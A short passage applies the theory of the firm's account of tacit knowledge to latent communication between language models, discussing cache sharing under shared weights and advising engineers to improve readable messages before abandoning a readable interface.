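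According to one argument, firms move tacit knowledge more easily than markets do. Applied to language models, it would favor linking internal states or sharing a model when knowledge is hard to write down. Part of the argument does apply, because colleagues share a code for communicating that an outside licensee lacks, and LatentMAS can pass a cache without translation because the sender and receiver have the same weights. In both cases, a close link is harder to replace than a written interface.

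Models must share weights to exchange caches directly, but they don't need to have the same owner. Two companies that run the same open-weight model could exchange caches, while two departments of one company that use different models would need to translate them. A receiver with the sender's weights can also rebuild a cache from the full text, whereas a firm cannot copy an engineer's know-how.

Like Kogut and Zander's survey, most tests of latent communication do not show whether the sender could have written down what it left out. Senders often omit facts they could easily state, as the agents on HiddenBench did. Engineers whose models lose information in a handoff should therefore try improving the messages before giving up a readable interface.
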